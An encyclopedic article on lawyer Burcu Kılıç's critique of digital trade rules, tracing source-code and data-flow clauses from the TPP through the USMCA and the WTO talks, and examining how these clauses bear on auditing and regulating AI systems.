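# Burcu Kılıç on digital trade rules, Big Tech power and AI governance

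## Kılıç's career and the trade rules she writes about

Burcu Kılıç, who publishes as Burcu Kilic, is a Turkish lawyer who works on technology policy and international trade. She argues that large technology companies have used trade agreements to limit the laws governments can pass about data, software and online services. In her view, a government that signs such an agreement gives up some of its freedom to regulate future technologies.

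Kılıç makes the case at length in *Digital trade rules: Big Tech's end run around domestic regulations* (2021), a paper for the German political foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung. By Big Tech she means the few companies that dominate platforms, cloud computing and AI infrastructure, chiefly Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple.

Digital trade rules, called e-commerce rules in older treaties, are treaty provisions on data, software, online services and electronic commerce. A source-code clause is a promise not to make foreign companies hand over source code, the text programmers write to make software, or give access to it. A data-flow rule is a promise not to restrict cross-border data transfers, subject to exceptions. Many of these treaties also restrict data localisation requirements, which are laws that require data to be stored or processed inside the country.

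### Career

Kılıç earned a law degree at Ankara University and master's degrees in information technology law at Stockholm University and intellectual property law at Queen Mary University of London. She also completed her doctorate at Queen Mary and taught patent law there. By 2014 she was working on access to medicines at Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation in Washington, DC.

By 2019 she was directing Public Citizen's Digital Rights Program. That year the organisation began campaigning to break up Facebook, Amazon and Google. As Rosen reported in *Public Citizen Joins the Fight to Break Up and Regulate Big Tech*, it also wanted companies to disclose the algorithms that help decide who gets benefits, jobs, housing, credit and insurance. She kept working on medicines after she took up data. Stanford PACS's *Burcu Kilic*, a profile from her time as a fellow there, describes her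 running both the digital programme and the medicines research, and working on access to Covid-19 technologies.

Her fellowship at Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab ran from 2021 to 2022. She later became head of policy at the Minderoo Foundation's Frontier Technology initiative, and then a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy named her a technology and human rights fellow for 2024–25.

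Kılıç's staff page at George Washington University's Elliott School lists her current posts as part-time professorial lecturer there and senior fellow at CIGI. It still mentions the Harvard fellowship, but that has probably ended, since the renamed Carr-Ryan Center did not list her among its fellows for 2025–26 or its technology fellows for 2026–27.

### From patents to data

Kılıç's doctoral thesis, *Boosting pharmaceutical innovation in the post-trips era*, is about how a developing country can keep its own drug industry under the TRIPS Agreement. TRIPS is the World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on intellectual property, negotiated in the 1990s. It requires members to grant 20-year patents in all fields of technology, including medicines. Kılıç accepted that a country needs a well-constructed patent system, but she argued that strong patents alone do not produce innovation and that a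 country also needs science policy, research capacity and firms able to absorb new technology.

The thesis became a book, *Boosting Pharmaceutical Innovation in the Post-TRIPS Era*, which Edward Elgar Publishing brought out in 2014. In it she compares the United States, Japan, South Korea and Israel, then examines the Israeli drug maker Teva. She recommends, among other things, that countries adapt patent law to their own conditions, which they can do only if their treaties allow it. This concern for policy space, the range of laws a government can pass without breaching its trade commitments, recurs in her later work.

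The book was not hostile to industry either. *Boosting Pharma Innovation after TRIPS* (2014), a review on the intellectual property blog IPKat, highlights her praise for Israel, where patent policymakers consult the drug companies. She thought developing countries should do the same. This view is compatible with her later complaints about corporate influence on trade talks, although the two seem slightly at odds. Israel was making its own policy with firms it could also regulate, whereas a trade negotiator sets rules for other countries too.

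Kılıç worked on the patent and e-commerce chapters of the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which twelve countries around the Pacific, including the United States and Japan, concluded in 2015. For the patent study, *The Trans Pacific Partnership Agreement, intellectual property and medicines* (Gleeson, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), she and three co-authors compared six obligations, such as longer patent terms and exclusive rights over drug-trial data, with the existing law of all twelve countries.

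Australia and the United States would have had to change nothing. Vietnam, with an income of about $2,100 a head, might have had to change its law on all six points, and Brunei, Malaysia, Mexico and Peru on four each. Chile, which had already had a trade agreement with the United States for more than a decade, was the only developing country that would have had no changes to make. Negotiators gave the poorer countries extra time on some obligations, up to ten years in a few cases, but every member would eventually have had to meet the same standard.

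Kılıç makes much the same complaint about data rules, that one text, close to existing US law, is applied to countries in very different positions. The analogy with drug patents is weaker here because a data-flow rule gives no company an exclusive right. A longer patent keeps cheap copies of a drug off the market for a known period, and health economists can estimate the cost. A data-flow rule takes a policy option away from governments, and the harm depends on whether they would have used it, and used it well.

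Her early work also shaped her proposals. The 2014 book has a chapter on the national innovation system, the idea that innovation comes from firms, universities and public bodies interacting, not from any single law. Her 2025 paper for CIGI, *AI, Innovation and the Public Good*, applies the same framework to AI.

### How a trade agreement binds a government

A trade agreement is a set of promises between states, such as a promise not to charge customs duties on downloads. It also contains exceptions, which allow a government that meets stated conditions to take a measure the main rule would forbid.

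If one member believes that another's law breaks a commitment and that no exception covers it, it can ask for consultations and, if these fail, take the case to a panel of arbitrators. The panel cannot strike the law down as a constitutional court might. But if the government that passed the law loses and keeps it, the winner may suspend trade benefits, typically by raising tariffs on the loser's exports. A dispute about privacy can therefore hurt farmers or car makers, who will then press their government to give way. To avoid this risk, many governments ask their trade lawyers about a bill before introducing it.

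Some treaties also let a foreign company bring a claim itself. Under investor-state dispute settlement, an investor asks arbitrators to order the government to pay compensation. Gleeson and colleagues mention the case that the drug company Eli Lilly brought against Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement over Canadian court rulings that had invalidated two of its patents. Lilly lost in 2017, but Canada spent years defending the case.

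Kılıç applied this framework to data in *The Highlights of the Trans-Pacific Partnership E-commerce Chapter* (Kilic and Israel, 2015), written with Tamir Israel of an internet policy clinic at the University of Ottawa. The analysis is dated 5 November 2015, the day the TPP governments released the agreement's text.

Kılıç and Israel first object to what trade lawyers call a negative list. Each government lists the existing laws it wants to shield from certain rules, and it has to persuade the other members to accept the list. Whatever it leaves off falls under the rules, even in industries that do not exist when the treaty takes effect. So if a government did not foresee a technology in 2015, its list does not shield a law about that technology ten years later. This part of their analysis holds up best, although they concede in a footnote that some schedules leave room for future changes.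 The objection also matters less where an exception is wide enough to cover the new law.

They think that the exception to the data-flow rule is narrow. Take a country that stops companies from sending health records to places with no privacy law. If another member challenges the ban, the government has to show that:

- the ban serves a legitimate public policy objective, a term that the treaty does not define;
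- it does not apply the ban in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or disguises a restriction on trade;
- the ban restricts transfers no more than the objective requires.

The defence fails if the government fails any one of these tests. The last is the hardest to meet, because a challenger can nearly always suggest a milder measure, such as a contract in which the foreign recipient promises to protect the records. The government may have good reasons to distrust such contracts, but it would have to persuade the arbitrators that it does.

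Kilic and Israel present the burden of proof as a key difference between the TPP exception and the general exceptions in the WTO's services agreement, on which the TPP wording draws. This overstates the difference, because WTO panels also expect a government that relies on an exception to prove that it qualifies. Governments do bear this burden under the TPP, but they had already borne it at the WTO for twenty years.

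Their better criticism is that the chapter requires members to let personal data flow to any other member country but demands very little privacy protection there. Each country must have a legal framework for privacy, but a footnote lets it meet that duty merely by enforcing companies' voluntary promises. A country with strict privacy law therefore has to let personal data go to a country with weak law, or defend its refusal under the exception.

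They also report that the chapter does not apply to government procurement or government-held data, so a British Columbia law that kept public bodies' records in Canada could stand. They add that the source-code clause covers only mass-market software and excludes critical infrastructure.

Kılıç's account of investor claims has shifted. In 2015 she and Israel wrote that a privacy limit on data transfers could contribute to a breach of the TPP's separate investment chapter, and that an investor could then sue. In her 2021 paper she wrote that any e-commerce dispute under the treaty is open to investor claims. The 2015 account is right. An investor has to show that the government broke one of the investment chapter's guarantees, such as fair treatment or compensation for expropriation, and a breach of the e-commerce chapter alone is not enough. The 2015 analysis also contains an error, in a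 passage on open-source licences. For most digital rules the realistic threat is a case from another government, and governments have diplomatic reasons to hold back that companies do not.

The TPP's members saw the chapter differently. In its *Chapter Summary* (2016), Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) called the ability to move information across borders essential to business. Kılıç does not seriously dispute this. A bank or an airline could hardly operate otherwise. She and the department disagree about how much a government should have to prove before it may interrupt the flow of information.

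### How the TPP text became a template

US trade agreements had e-commerce chapters before the TPP. Every agreement since the one with Chile in 2004 has included such a chapter, but the early chapters committed the parties to little. Kılıç calls the TPP the US technology industry's first successful attempt to set the American trade agenda through an international agreement.

No draft of the e-commerce chapter leaked, so nobody outside the talks could check its wording until November 2015, a month after the negotiations had closed. Drafts of the intellectual property chapter did leak, in 2011, 2013 and 2014, and critics used them to campaign against the patent rules. The final proposals were milder than the first American ones, and the drug industry complained of a failure. Kılıç said in a Public Citizen statement in October 2015 that the companies had won a lot and "should stop crying crocodile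 tears". She still seems to have had some influence from outside the talks. According to *Digital Rights Team*, published by her employer, Public Citizen, a former Mexican negotiator told a UN internet forum in 2017 that some of the treaty's good outcomes were her doing.

The twelve governments signed the TPP in February 2016. It could take effect only if at least six of them, with 85% of the group's combined output, ratified it, which was impossible without the United States. President Trump withdrew the United States on 23 January 2017. The other eleven met in Hanoi that May, agreed to look for a way to save the treaty, and turned it into the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP).

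They kept every e-commerce rule but suspended or changed 22 of more than a thousand provisions, mostly on investment and intellectual property, including some of the medicine rules Kılıç had fought.

Once the United States had left, the eleven remaining governments were free to drop what American companies had wanted. They did so for medicines but not for data, which is awkward for a simple version of Kılıç's argument. She replies that US companies still gain, because members generally apply the rules without asking where a company comes from. That is true, but it explains why the companies were content, not why the governments kept the chapter. One likely reason is that they hoped the United States would come back. Gleeson and colleagues, writing in August 2017, expected the remaining members to preserve as much of the text as they could for this reason, and Japan in particular wanted to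 reopen very little. Another likely reason is that several of the eleven had come to want the rules for themselves. The leaks may also have mattered, because the patent chapter had faced organised opponents for four years and the e-commerce chapter had not.

The United States then used the same wording in the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, and in a digital agreement with Japan. Both went further than the TPP. As Kılıç points out, they have no public policy exception to the ban on data localisation. The USMCA gives less to investors, however, because it ended investor claims between the United States and Canada and narrowed them between the United States and Mexico.

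Her 2021 paper also traces the template to the Japan–United Kingdom, Australia–Singapore, Chile–Brazil and Chile–Uruguay agreements, and to the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. She adds that most of the proposals in the WTO's e-commerce talks looked like copies of the CPTPP with small changes.

Two agreements on her list don't belong there. Japan and Mongolia signed theirs in February 2015, eight months before the TPP talks ended. The other is the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asian agreement that has China as a member. It contains rules on data flows and localisation, but it lets each government judge for itself whether a restriction is necessary. It also has no source-code clause, and members cannot take e-commerce disputes to a panel, so a government that signs it gives up very little.

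Still, trade specialists who do not share her politics agree about the pattern. Burri (2023), a scholar of trade law, treats the CPTPP and the USMCA as the most advanced templates for digital trade. *Reinforce, Don't Reopen*, written by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington for the 2026 review of the USMCA, defends that treaty's digital chapter as the first written and enforceable rules for North American digital trade, which is now worth more than $250 billion a year. The CPTPP's members have also been reviewing their digital chapter. The *Report of the Track 1.5 Process to Review and Update the CPTPP* (2025), from the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC), a network of people from business, academia and government, recommends ways to keep it at "the highest possible standard". The report's working group included experts from China, which is not a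 CPTPP member but has applied to join.

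## Source-code clauses and the inspection of AI systems

Kılıç helped write the most detailed version of her argument about AI. In September 2024 Emily Jones, a public policy scholar at Oxford, and Philippa Collins, a law lecturer at Bristol, held a workshop on trade rules and AI regulation. On 1 October they and six colleagues, including Kılıç, sent written evidence to a House of Lords committee studying digital trade. On 9 October the group published a version of it as an Oxford policy brief, *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (2024).

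The group argues that auditors need to see inside an AI system to judge it properly, so governments will have to make companies open up their systems. Source-code clauses limit governments' power to require this, and the group thinks the clauses' exceptions are too narrow for AI regulation, even in the newest treaties.

Kılıç had made a related point on her own in 2021, writing that limits on disclosing code create "a barrier to due process" and that secrecy may reinforce bias and discrimination. Someone turned down for a job or a loan by a system may be unable to contest the decision without learning how the system reached it. But part of this complaint is about trade-secret law, which companies can use to resist disclosure in national courts whether or not a treaty exists.

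### What an auditor needs to see

The simplest audit is a black-box test, in which the auditor sends inputs to a system and studies the outputs. To test a hiring system, an auditor might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and trace how it processes an application. Auditors may also want the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

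Jones and colleagues argue that more access allows a more thorough audit. Developers usually offer only black-box access because they worry about their trade secrets and bad results. Jones and colleagues warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, since it may persuade the public to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. They also think the UK's experiment with voluntary access showed the need for a legal duty. Legislators have begun to require audits. Large frontier AI developers in Illinois will need an independent one every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

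The group's two British examples offer little support for the trade argument, because both were government systems and digital trade chapters generally don't cover what governments buy for their own use. One was the algorithm that set A-level grades during the pandemic. The other was a Home Office tool for sorting visa applications, which the department withdrew over concerns about racism.

Source code may not be what an auditor most needs. If a programmer wrote a credit-scoring program's rules by hand, an auditor can learn from the code how the program treats applicants. The code that runs a large language model reveals much less, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights and training data. The group acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much disclosure an effective audit of such models requires. This supports their case for keeping options open, but it also means they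 cannot show that a ban on demanding source code would prevent an effective audit.

### One hiring system under three treaties

Suppose a regulator wants to read a hiring system's code before the system goes on sale, to look for rules that put women at a disadvantage. If the company that owns the system is from another treaty member, whether the regulator can read the code depends on which treaty applies.

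| | CPTPP, Article 14.17 | USMCA, Article 19.16 | UK–Ukraine, Article 132-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden demand | Source code, as a condition for import, distribution, sale or use | The same, plus algorithms expressed in the code | Source code and the algorithms in it, with no link to import or sale |
| Software covered | Mass-market software, but not critical infrastructure | All software | All software |
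| Main exception | Orders to change code so that it complies with the law | Access for a "specific" investigation, inspection, examination or proceeding | Access for the same purposes, without the word "specific" |
| Who may demand access under the exception | Nobody | Regulators and courts | Regulators, courts and designated conformity assessment bodies |

Under the CPTPP, which kept the TPP's wording, the regulator probably could not require access to the code before sale, because Article 14.17 of the treaty's *Electronic Commerce* chapter forbids making such access a condition of sale. The regulator may order the company to change unlawful code, but the article gives it no right to read the code to find out what needs changing.

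A government could try to invoke the treaty's general exceptions, which cover matters such as public order and human health. The group cites legal scholars who advise regulators to rely on these exceptions only for high-risk systems. A biased hiring system might qualify, but the government could not be sure that it would.

The CPTPP ban has its own limits, however. It covers only mass-market software, which may not include a system that a developer builds for one bank. Kilic and Israel complained in 2015 that the treaty does not define the term. They also worried that the article mentions court orders in patent disputes but not in disputes about discrimination or privacy. Much of this worry is resolved by the phrase "as a condition", which limits the ban to code demanded as a condition for selling the software. A judge who orders a company to produce code in a discrimination case is not setting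 such a condition.

Kılıç and Israel were mistaken to fear that a court would breach the treaty by enforcing an open-source licence. Many of these licences require anyone who distributes a modified program to publish its code, but the article restricts what governments may require, and this duty comes from a licence that the distributor chose to rely on. Lawyers at the Software Freedom Law Center, who advise free-software projects, responded to the concern in Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 Free Software* (2015) under the heading "no harm, no foul".

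The CPTPP article protects only software "owned by a person of another Party", and the United States is not a party. An American company that holds its code at home gets no protection from it, although a subsidiary in Japan or Singapore that owned the code might. The USMCA is more important to Kılıç's case against Big Tech because it protects American companies against Canadian and Mexican regulators.

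The regulator would be in a stronger position under the USMCA. Its digital chapter lets a regulator obtain source code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" (International Trade Administration, *Digital Trade*, 2023). The regulator must protect the code from unauthorised disclosure. Jones and colleagues report criticism that the clause allows only case-by-case access and does not allow regulation before sale.

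The USMCA probably allows a regulator to examine one named hiring system, but not to run a general licensing scheme. Nothing in the text requires the system to be on sale already or the regulator to suspect a breach. A law that made every vendor deposit its code before launch would be much harder to defend, because of the word "specific" in the text. The agreement also provides for the company to hand the code to the regulatory body, and it does not mention private auditors.

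The UK government's *UK-Ukraine Digital Trade Agreement* (2023) matters mainly as an example of recent British drafting. Its ban is wider than the other two because it applies to any demand for code, not just to conditions of import or sale. Its exception is also wider, because it drops the word "specific" and adds conformity assessment bodies, which are organisations that test products against legal requirements, often before sale. The group reads the exception as allowing checks both before and after a product reaches the market, and calls it significant progress. The article does not mention timing, but this is the natural reading, and under it a regulator should be able to get the code it asks for.

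### Gaps in the newest wording

None of the three treaties defines source code. International law gives an undefined treaty term its ordinary meaning, but computer scientists told the group that "source code" has no settled meaning. Jones and colleagues therefore think it might cover algorithms, training data and datasets. Including training data seems doubtful, because a collection of old job applications, for example, does not instruct a computer to do anything.

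Model weights are a harder case because no programmer writes them, yet the system cannot run without them. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* from ICPA, an association of trade-compliance professionals, lists a side letter on source code and weights as a possible result of the treaty's review. This is speculation about a negotiation, but it suggests that the present text leaves open whether it covers weights.

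The group also worries about application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software sends requests to a system. If "source code" includes them, even black-box testing could become difficult. Kristina Irion, an Amsterdam law scholar who later joined the group, had already argued in a 2021 study that the clause would protect the interfaces auditors need. Still, a regulator with a test account can use the software without seeing its code. The risk is greater if a law requires the company to hand over the interface's code.

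The UK–Ukraine exception also has gaps in who may inspect source code. It covers regulators, courts and designated conformity assessment bodies, but it does not define the last of these, so the private auditing firms the UK hopes to rely on may or may not qualify. It does not cover trade unions or consumer groups, and it covers local authorities only when they act as regulators or carry out a regulator's decision. If Parliament gave unions a right to have an expert read the code of a system that sets workers' shifts, no exception in the article would cover that right. The exception also leaves out arbitration and mediation, where many disputes between workers and employers, or between users and platforms, end.

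Independent repairers could have the same problem. TACD, a transatlantic network of consumer groups whose digital policy committee Kılıç once co-chaired, warns that manufacturers may use source-code clauses to resist laws that make them share repair software.

A government can work around some of these gaps. A footnote to the UK–Ukraine article leaves an algorithm unprotected when someone describes it in another form, "including in prose", so a law could require an employer's software supplier to explain in writing what its system measures and how it weighs each factor. Many unions would find this explanation more useful than the code.

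The exclusion for government procurement is also incomplete. It may not cover a private contractor that runs a public service or a company that supplies one component to the main supplier. The group would like procurement exclusions to cover such cases, including needs that arise years after the contract.

### Forced technology transfer and the two remedies

Governments wrote these clauses to stop forced technology transfer, in which a country lets a foreign company sell there only if it hands over its technology. A ministry that obtains source code this way could pass it to a local competitor. The Datasphere Initiative's *Negotiating competing interests in the Datasphere* treats this as the strongest reason for the clause. Australia's trade department, DFAT, gave exporters the same reason in *Electronic commerce*, promising that they would not have to hand over "valuable source code" to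 sell in a TPP country. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, counts the protection of code and algorithms among USMCA's most important commitments.

Jones and colleagues reply that the governments that force such transfers have not signed treaties with source-code clauses, so the clauses protect companies where they face little danger. They add that a company cannot normally invoke the clause itself and must persuade its government to act.

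The first reply is good but may not last, because if the CPTPP's members accepted China's application, Article 14.17 would apply to the country that exporters worry about most. A source-code clause may also discourage a government from starting the practice, though this would be hard to prove.

The group offers two remedies. The policy brief clearly favors the first, which is to drop the clause and rely on trade-secret law. Article 39 of TRIPS already requires WTO members to protect confidential business information against unfair commercial use, and new trade agreements could repeat that duty while leaving regulators free to inspect AI systems. Companies would continue to defend their secrets in national courts.

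This remedy is somewhat at odds with Kılıç's 2021 paper, in which she blamed trade-secret protection for entrenching bias. The group proposes to address this by writing exceptions for AI transparency and regulation into the trade-secret articles. The harder problem is that trade-secret law works best against a dishonest competitor. If a government demands the code under its own legislation, which is the situation the source-code clause was meant to deal with, the company has to ask that country's courts for help. The group concedes that its proposal depends on the trading partner's law and is limited by the well-known difficulty of enforcing intellectual property abroad.

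The other remedy is to keep the clause and rewrite it. The group would:

- define source code narrowly and state that APIs fall outside it;
- cover any assessment carried out by or for a regulator or court, whoever does the work;
- make room for audits by companies, consumers and workers;
- confirm that existing exceptions in copyright and trade-secret law still apply.

They also suggest a broad exception for AI regulation, so that negotiators need not revise the list each time the technology changes. The model is the EU's agreement with New Zealand, which lets each side adopt whatever measures "it deems appropriate" to protect personal data. Such wording would give governments most of the freedom they would gain from deleting the clause. It would also weaken the protection against forced transfer, since a government could describe a demand for code as AI regulation. A requirement to keep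 the code confidential, as in the UK–Ukraine text, would reduce that risk.

Redrafting the clause seems better than deleting it where a treaty partner might force companies to transfer source code. Between countries that do not force such transfers, the clause protects very little, and deleting it would do almost no harm.

The group wanted the UK to consult more widely, whichever remedy it chose. Technology companies had been able to comment regularly through an official advisory group, since disbanded, but unions, consumer groups and academics had no equivalent. The group proposed a standing body that would include all of them, along with regulators and the AI Safety Institute, and would publish its membership and a summary of each meeting.

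### Effects on actual laws

Defenders of the existing rules think the rules already leave enough room. In its comments on the USMCA review, the technology industry association CCIA (2025) calls the treaty's commitments "sufficiently flexible" for changes in domestic law. CCIA also points out that other countries have put similar rules in agreements among themselves, and takes this as a sign of growing consensus. But these countries have kept widening the exceptions as they copied the clause, and the United States withdrew its support for such clauses in October 2023. Any consensus is for a weaker rule than the one in the CPTPP.

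The best evidence that a clause has affected a law comes from the EU. In 2021 Irion finished a study for a German consumer organisation. It concluded that the source-code clause the EU supported in trade talks would restrict the EU's own right to regulate AI, according to the University of Amsterdam's summary, *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021). EU trade documents had not mentioned AI. Słok-Wódkowska and Mazur, who are outside the 2024 group, also found in *Secrecy by Default* (2022) that such clauses protect code at the expense of states' regulatory power.

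Irion then obtained internal European Commission documents through a freedom of information request. Luca Bertuzzi reported on them in the 2023 Euractiv article *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*. The documents recorded several requests from the Commission's trade department to the officials responsible for the draft AI Act. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission restricted public authorities' and outside auditors' access to source code because of a digital trade agreement.

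The Commission was reluctant to release papers of this kind. When a non-governmental organisation asked for the trade department's AI Act documents, the Commission identified 14, withheld two and released only parts of others (European Ombudsman, *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents*, 2024). The Commission said disclosure could harm negotiations with Japan and at the WTO. It released much more after the Ombudsman opened an inquiry.

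Here a trade commitment influenced a law without any dispute or penalty, much as Kılıç would predict, but it narrowed access to source code without preventing it. The final AI Act still lets authorities see the source code of a high-risk system when they need it to check compliance and when tests and documents have proved insufficient. The Commission has since drafted enforcement rules that would go further and let it inspect the source code and weights of general-purpose models, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

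In New Zealand, Māori claimants brought concerns about the CPTPP to the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims that the government has breached its founding treaty with Māori. Jones and colleagues report that the Tribunal found the source-code clause did not adequately address Māori concerns about biased assumptions in algorithms and training data. The finding concerned a risk and did not identify a law that the clause had blocked. Jones and colleagues also say that New Zealand then stopped negotiating such clauses, including with the UK, but this cannot be quite right because its agreement with the EU, signed in July 2023, contains a source-code article that they themselves quote.

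The scope of the newer exceptions remains unsettled. India's agreement with the EU, whose text the two sides released in February 2026, allows access to code for investigations, inspections, examinations, enforcement and court proceedings, and to remedy breaches of competition law. Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, reads this as allowing access only once a case is under way, and concludes that India could not require routine audits before sale. But the 2024 group reads very similar wording in the UK–Ukraine agreement as allowing such audits.

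The group's reading seems better, since inspectors often examine products without suspecting anything. Kushe also argues that the EU keeps strong powers under its AI Act while India loses them. But the clause applies to both sides, so if the exception is wide enough for the AI Act, India could pass a similar law and rely on it too. Her stronger point is that India's agreement with the UK expressly mentions "algorithmic accountability" and the EU text does not. That difference gives a company a new argument.

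No tribunal appears to have ruled on which reading is correct. The EU and the UK have gone to arbitration over sandeel fishing, but there is no public record of either invoking Article 207, the source-code clause in their trade agreement. Until someone brings a case, a cautious government may draft laws to fit the narrower reading, and companies will have good reason to encourage this.

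## Data-flow rules, the WTO talks and the US reversal of 2023

Data-flow rules affect more laws than source-code clauses do, because about three quarters of all countries put some condition on sending personal data abroad. That figure appears in *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (Rangel, Vipra and Wallach, 2026), the latest full statement of the critics' legal argument. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, published the paper in May. Kılıç had made the core of the argument five years earlier.

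### The GDPR under the TPP test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. In 2021 Kılıç wrote that rules like it are "very unlikely to pass" the TPP's test, which requires that restrictions on data transfers be no "greater than are required to achieve the objective".

Under the GDPR, personal data may leave the EU freely if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects privacy adequately. By 2025 the Commission had recognised 15 jurisdictions. A company sending data anywhere else usually signs standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data. The European exporter stays liable for breaches.

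The EU is not a TPP member, but if it were, Malaysia, which is not among the 15, could bring a case against it. Malaysia would have little trouble showing that the GDPR restricts transfers, because the WTO's Appellate Body, in a dispute over Chinese raw materials, read "restriction" as covering anything with a limiting effect. The EU would then have to rely on the exception. Privacy would almost certainly count as a legitimate objective, so the argument would be about discrimination and necessity.

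Malaysia could argue that the EU's rules are not necessary by proposing a milder system, such as the Cross-Border Privacy Rules of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, under which private firms certify that a company meets a privacy code. The EU has a good answer, because WTO tribunals count an alternative only if it would give the level of protection that the government has chosen, and this one is weaker. Rangel and colleagues point out that it does not oblige companies to collect as little data as possible. The GDPR also offers a milder route of its own through the contractual clauses.

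Malaysia would do better to allege discrimination. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending data to American companies, because US surveillance law did not limit access to what was strictly necessary. The European Commission has since approved a third. Malaysia could ask why its own companies have no such arrangement.

Some trade lawyers share Kılıç's worry. In 2016 Irion, Svetlana Yakovleva and Marija Bartl concluded that the WTO's general exceptions, which many later treaties copy, would not protect the GDPR from a broad data-flow rule. In 2018 the Commission adopted a standard text for its own trade agreements with a broad privacy exception, which it later included in its agreement with New Zealand. This suggests that the Commission did not trust the usual exception. In a 2023 deal with Japan, it accepted a narrower exception than the one in its standard text.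 The deal protects a privacy law only if the law allows transfers under general and objective conditions.

Rangel and colleagues add that governments have failed in 46 of 48 attempts to defend a policy under the WTO's general exceptions. Rangel made this count for Public Citizen, Kılıç's former employer. The record is discouraging, but it comes from disputes that a complaining government thought it could win, and no WTO panel appears to have ruled on a law on personal data transfers.

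The UK is a partial test, because it joined the CPTPP in December 2024 with a privacy law modelled on the GDPR, and no member appears to have challenged that law. "Very unlikely" therefore seems too strong. A GDPR-style law could lose a challenge, mainly over how the government chooses which countries to approve, but a government with a consistent procedure would have a reasonable defence.

### Data localisation and other laws

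Kılıç complains that the ban on data localisation does not distinguish between forcing companies to keep data at home and regulating storage to protect privacy or supervise banks. The ban does not affect the GDPR, because the GDPR does not require anyone to store data in the EU. It matters more for narrower laws, such as Sweden's requirement that companies keep a copy of their accounting data in the country, though they may keep other copies anywhere. Rangel and colleagues think most treaty bans would forbid even this requirement.

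If a country with a law like Sweden's were in the TPP, it could invoke the public policy exception, but a challenger would reply that tax inspectors need quick access to the accounts, not a server in the country. The USMCA has no such exception. Kılıç's objection is therefore stronger here than for data flows. The case for the ban is also stronger, because keeping a poorly secured server in the country doesn't make it safer, and a small foreign company may be unable to afford a server in every market. The African Union's 2022 data policy framework also discourages localisation, except for specific kinds of sensitive data.

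Rangel and colleagues extend the argument to tax and AI policy, where it is more speculative. They suggest that if a government taxed sales of personal data, as a Washington state legislator proposed in 2017 at a rate of 3.3%, another government could challenge the tax as a restriction on transfers. But a tax that applies equally to domestic and foreign sales does not single out transfers abroad.

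They also discuss laws that could help new AI developers by making large companies share data with smaller rivals. They report that the US Chamber of Commerce has already called the EU's Data Act, which contains such duties, a restriction on data flows. The Data Act does limit some transfers of non-personal data, and a privacy exception would not cover those limits. A duty to share data is different, because the company must give data to more people and can still send it abroad.

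### From Buenos Aires to the Joint Statement Initiative

The WTO's work programme on e-commerce, which dates from 1998, only allows members to discuss the subject. To negotiate new rules, they needed a mandate from all 164 members. The United States, other rich countries and the remaining TPP members tried to get one at the ministerial conference in Buenos Aires in December 2017 but failed. According to the South Centre's *U-turn by the U.S. Trade Representative to rein in the Big Tech* (2023), most developing countries refused to consent.

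More than 70 WTO members then signed a joint statement in Buenos Aires and went ahead without the others. Their negotiations, the Joint Statement Initiative (JSI), began in 2019, led by Australia, Japan and Singapore. By 2021 the group had 86 members, which accounted for over 90% of world trade. Kılıç calls it a "VIP club", though any WTO member could join the talks.

The three largest participants wanted different things:

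- The United States proposed the USMCA's text, with binding rules on data flows, localisation and source code.
- China wanted help for online shopping and paperless trade, and protection against fraud. It avoided binding promises on data and defended each member's right to pursue "internet sovereignty".
- The EU supported free data flows and a ban on localisation, but with its own broad exception for privacy.

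Kılıç thought the American view was winning because most proposals looked like copies of the CPTPP. But the number of such proposals is weak evidence of how the talks would end, because China and the EU each had to agree.

Her main concern was for poorer countries. Many had no digital policy of their own, relied on foreign companies for digital services, and sent trade officials who knew little about the technology. She says rich countries nevertheless put them under "intense pressure" to negotiate binding rules, which would constrain any digital laws they passed later. She wanted them to write domestic rules first, with technical help from abroad.

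The point about sequence is persuasive, because a country cannot judge what it would give up by making a promise until it has decided what it wants to regulate. The claim of pressure is less well supported, because Kılıç names no country that was pressed and describes no threat or inducement. Some governments also stayed out of the talks or did not continue. Her 2021 paper lists six African participants: Benin, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Nigeria. Of these, only Benin and Burkina Faso are among the governments behind the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), although Cabo Verde, The Gambia and Mauritius have joined them.

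### The October 2023 decision

On 25 October 2023, at a negotiating session in Geneva, the United States withdrew its support for the proposals on data flows, data localisation and source code, including its own. The law firm Wiley described the change the next day in *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023). Business groups said the United States had also dropped its support for a rule against discriminating against foreign digital products.

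The Office of the US Trade Representative, or USTR (2023), explained that many countries, including the United States, were reconsidering their approach to data and source code, and that it wanted to leave "enough policy space for those debates to unfold". It added that the United States would remain active in the talks. In December, then Trade Representative Katherine Tai said it would be "policy suicide" to set international rules on data before the country had its own. Kılıç had made a similar argument about developing countries.

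The decision did not change existing treaties, including the data rules in the USMCA and the digital agreement with Japan. American policy space therefore grew only in the sense that the country made no new commitments.

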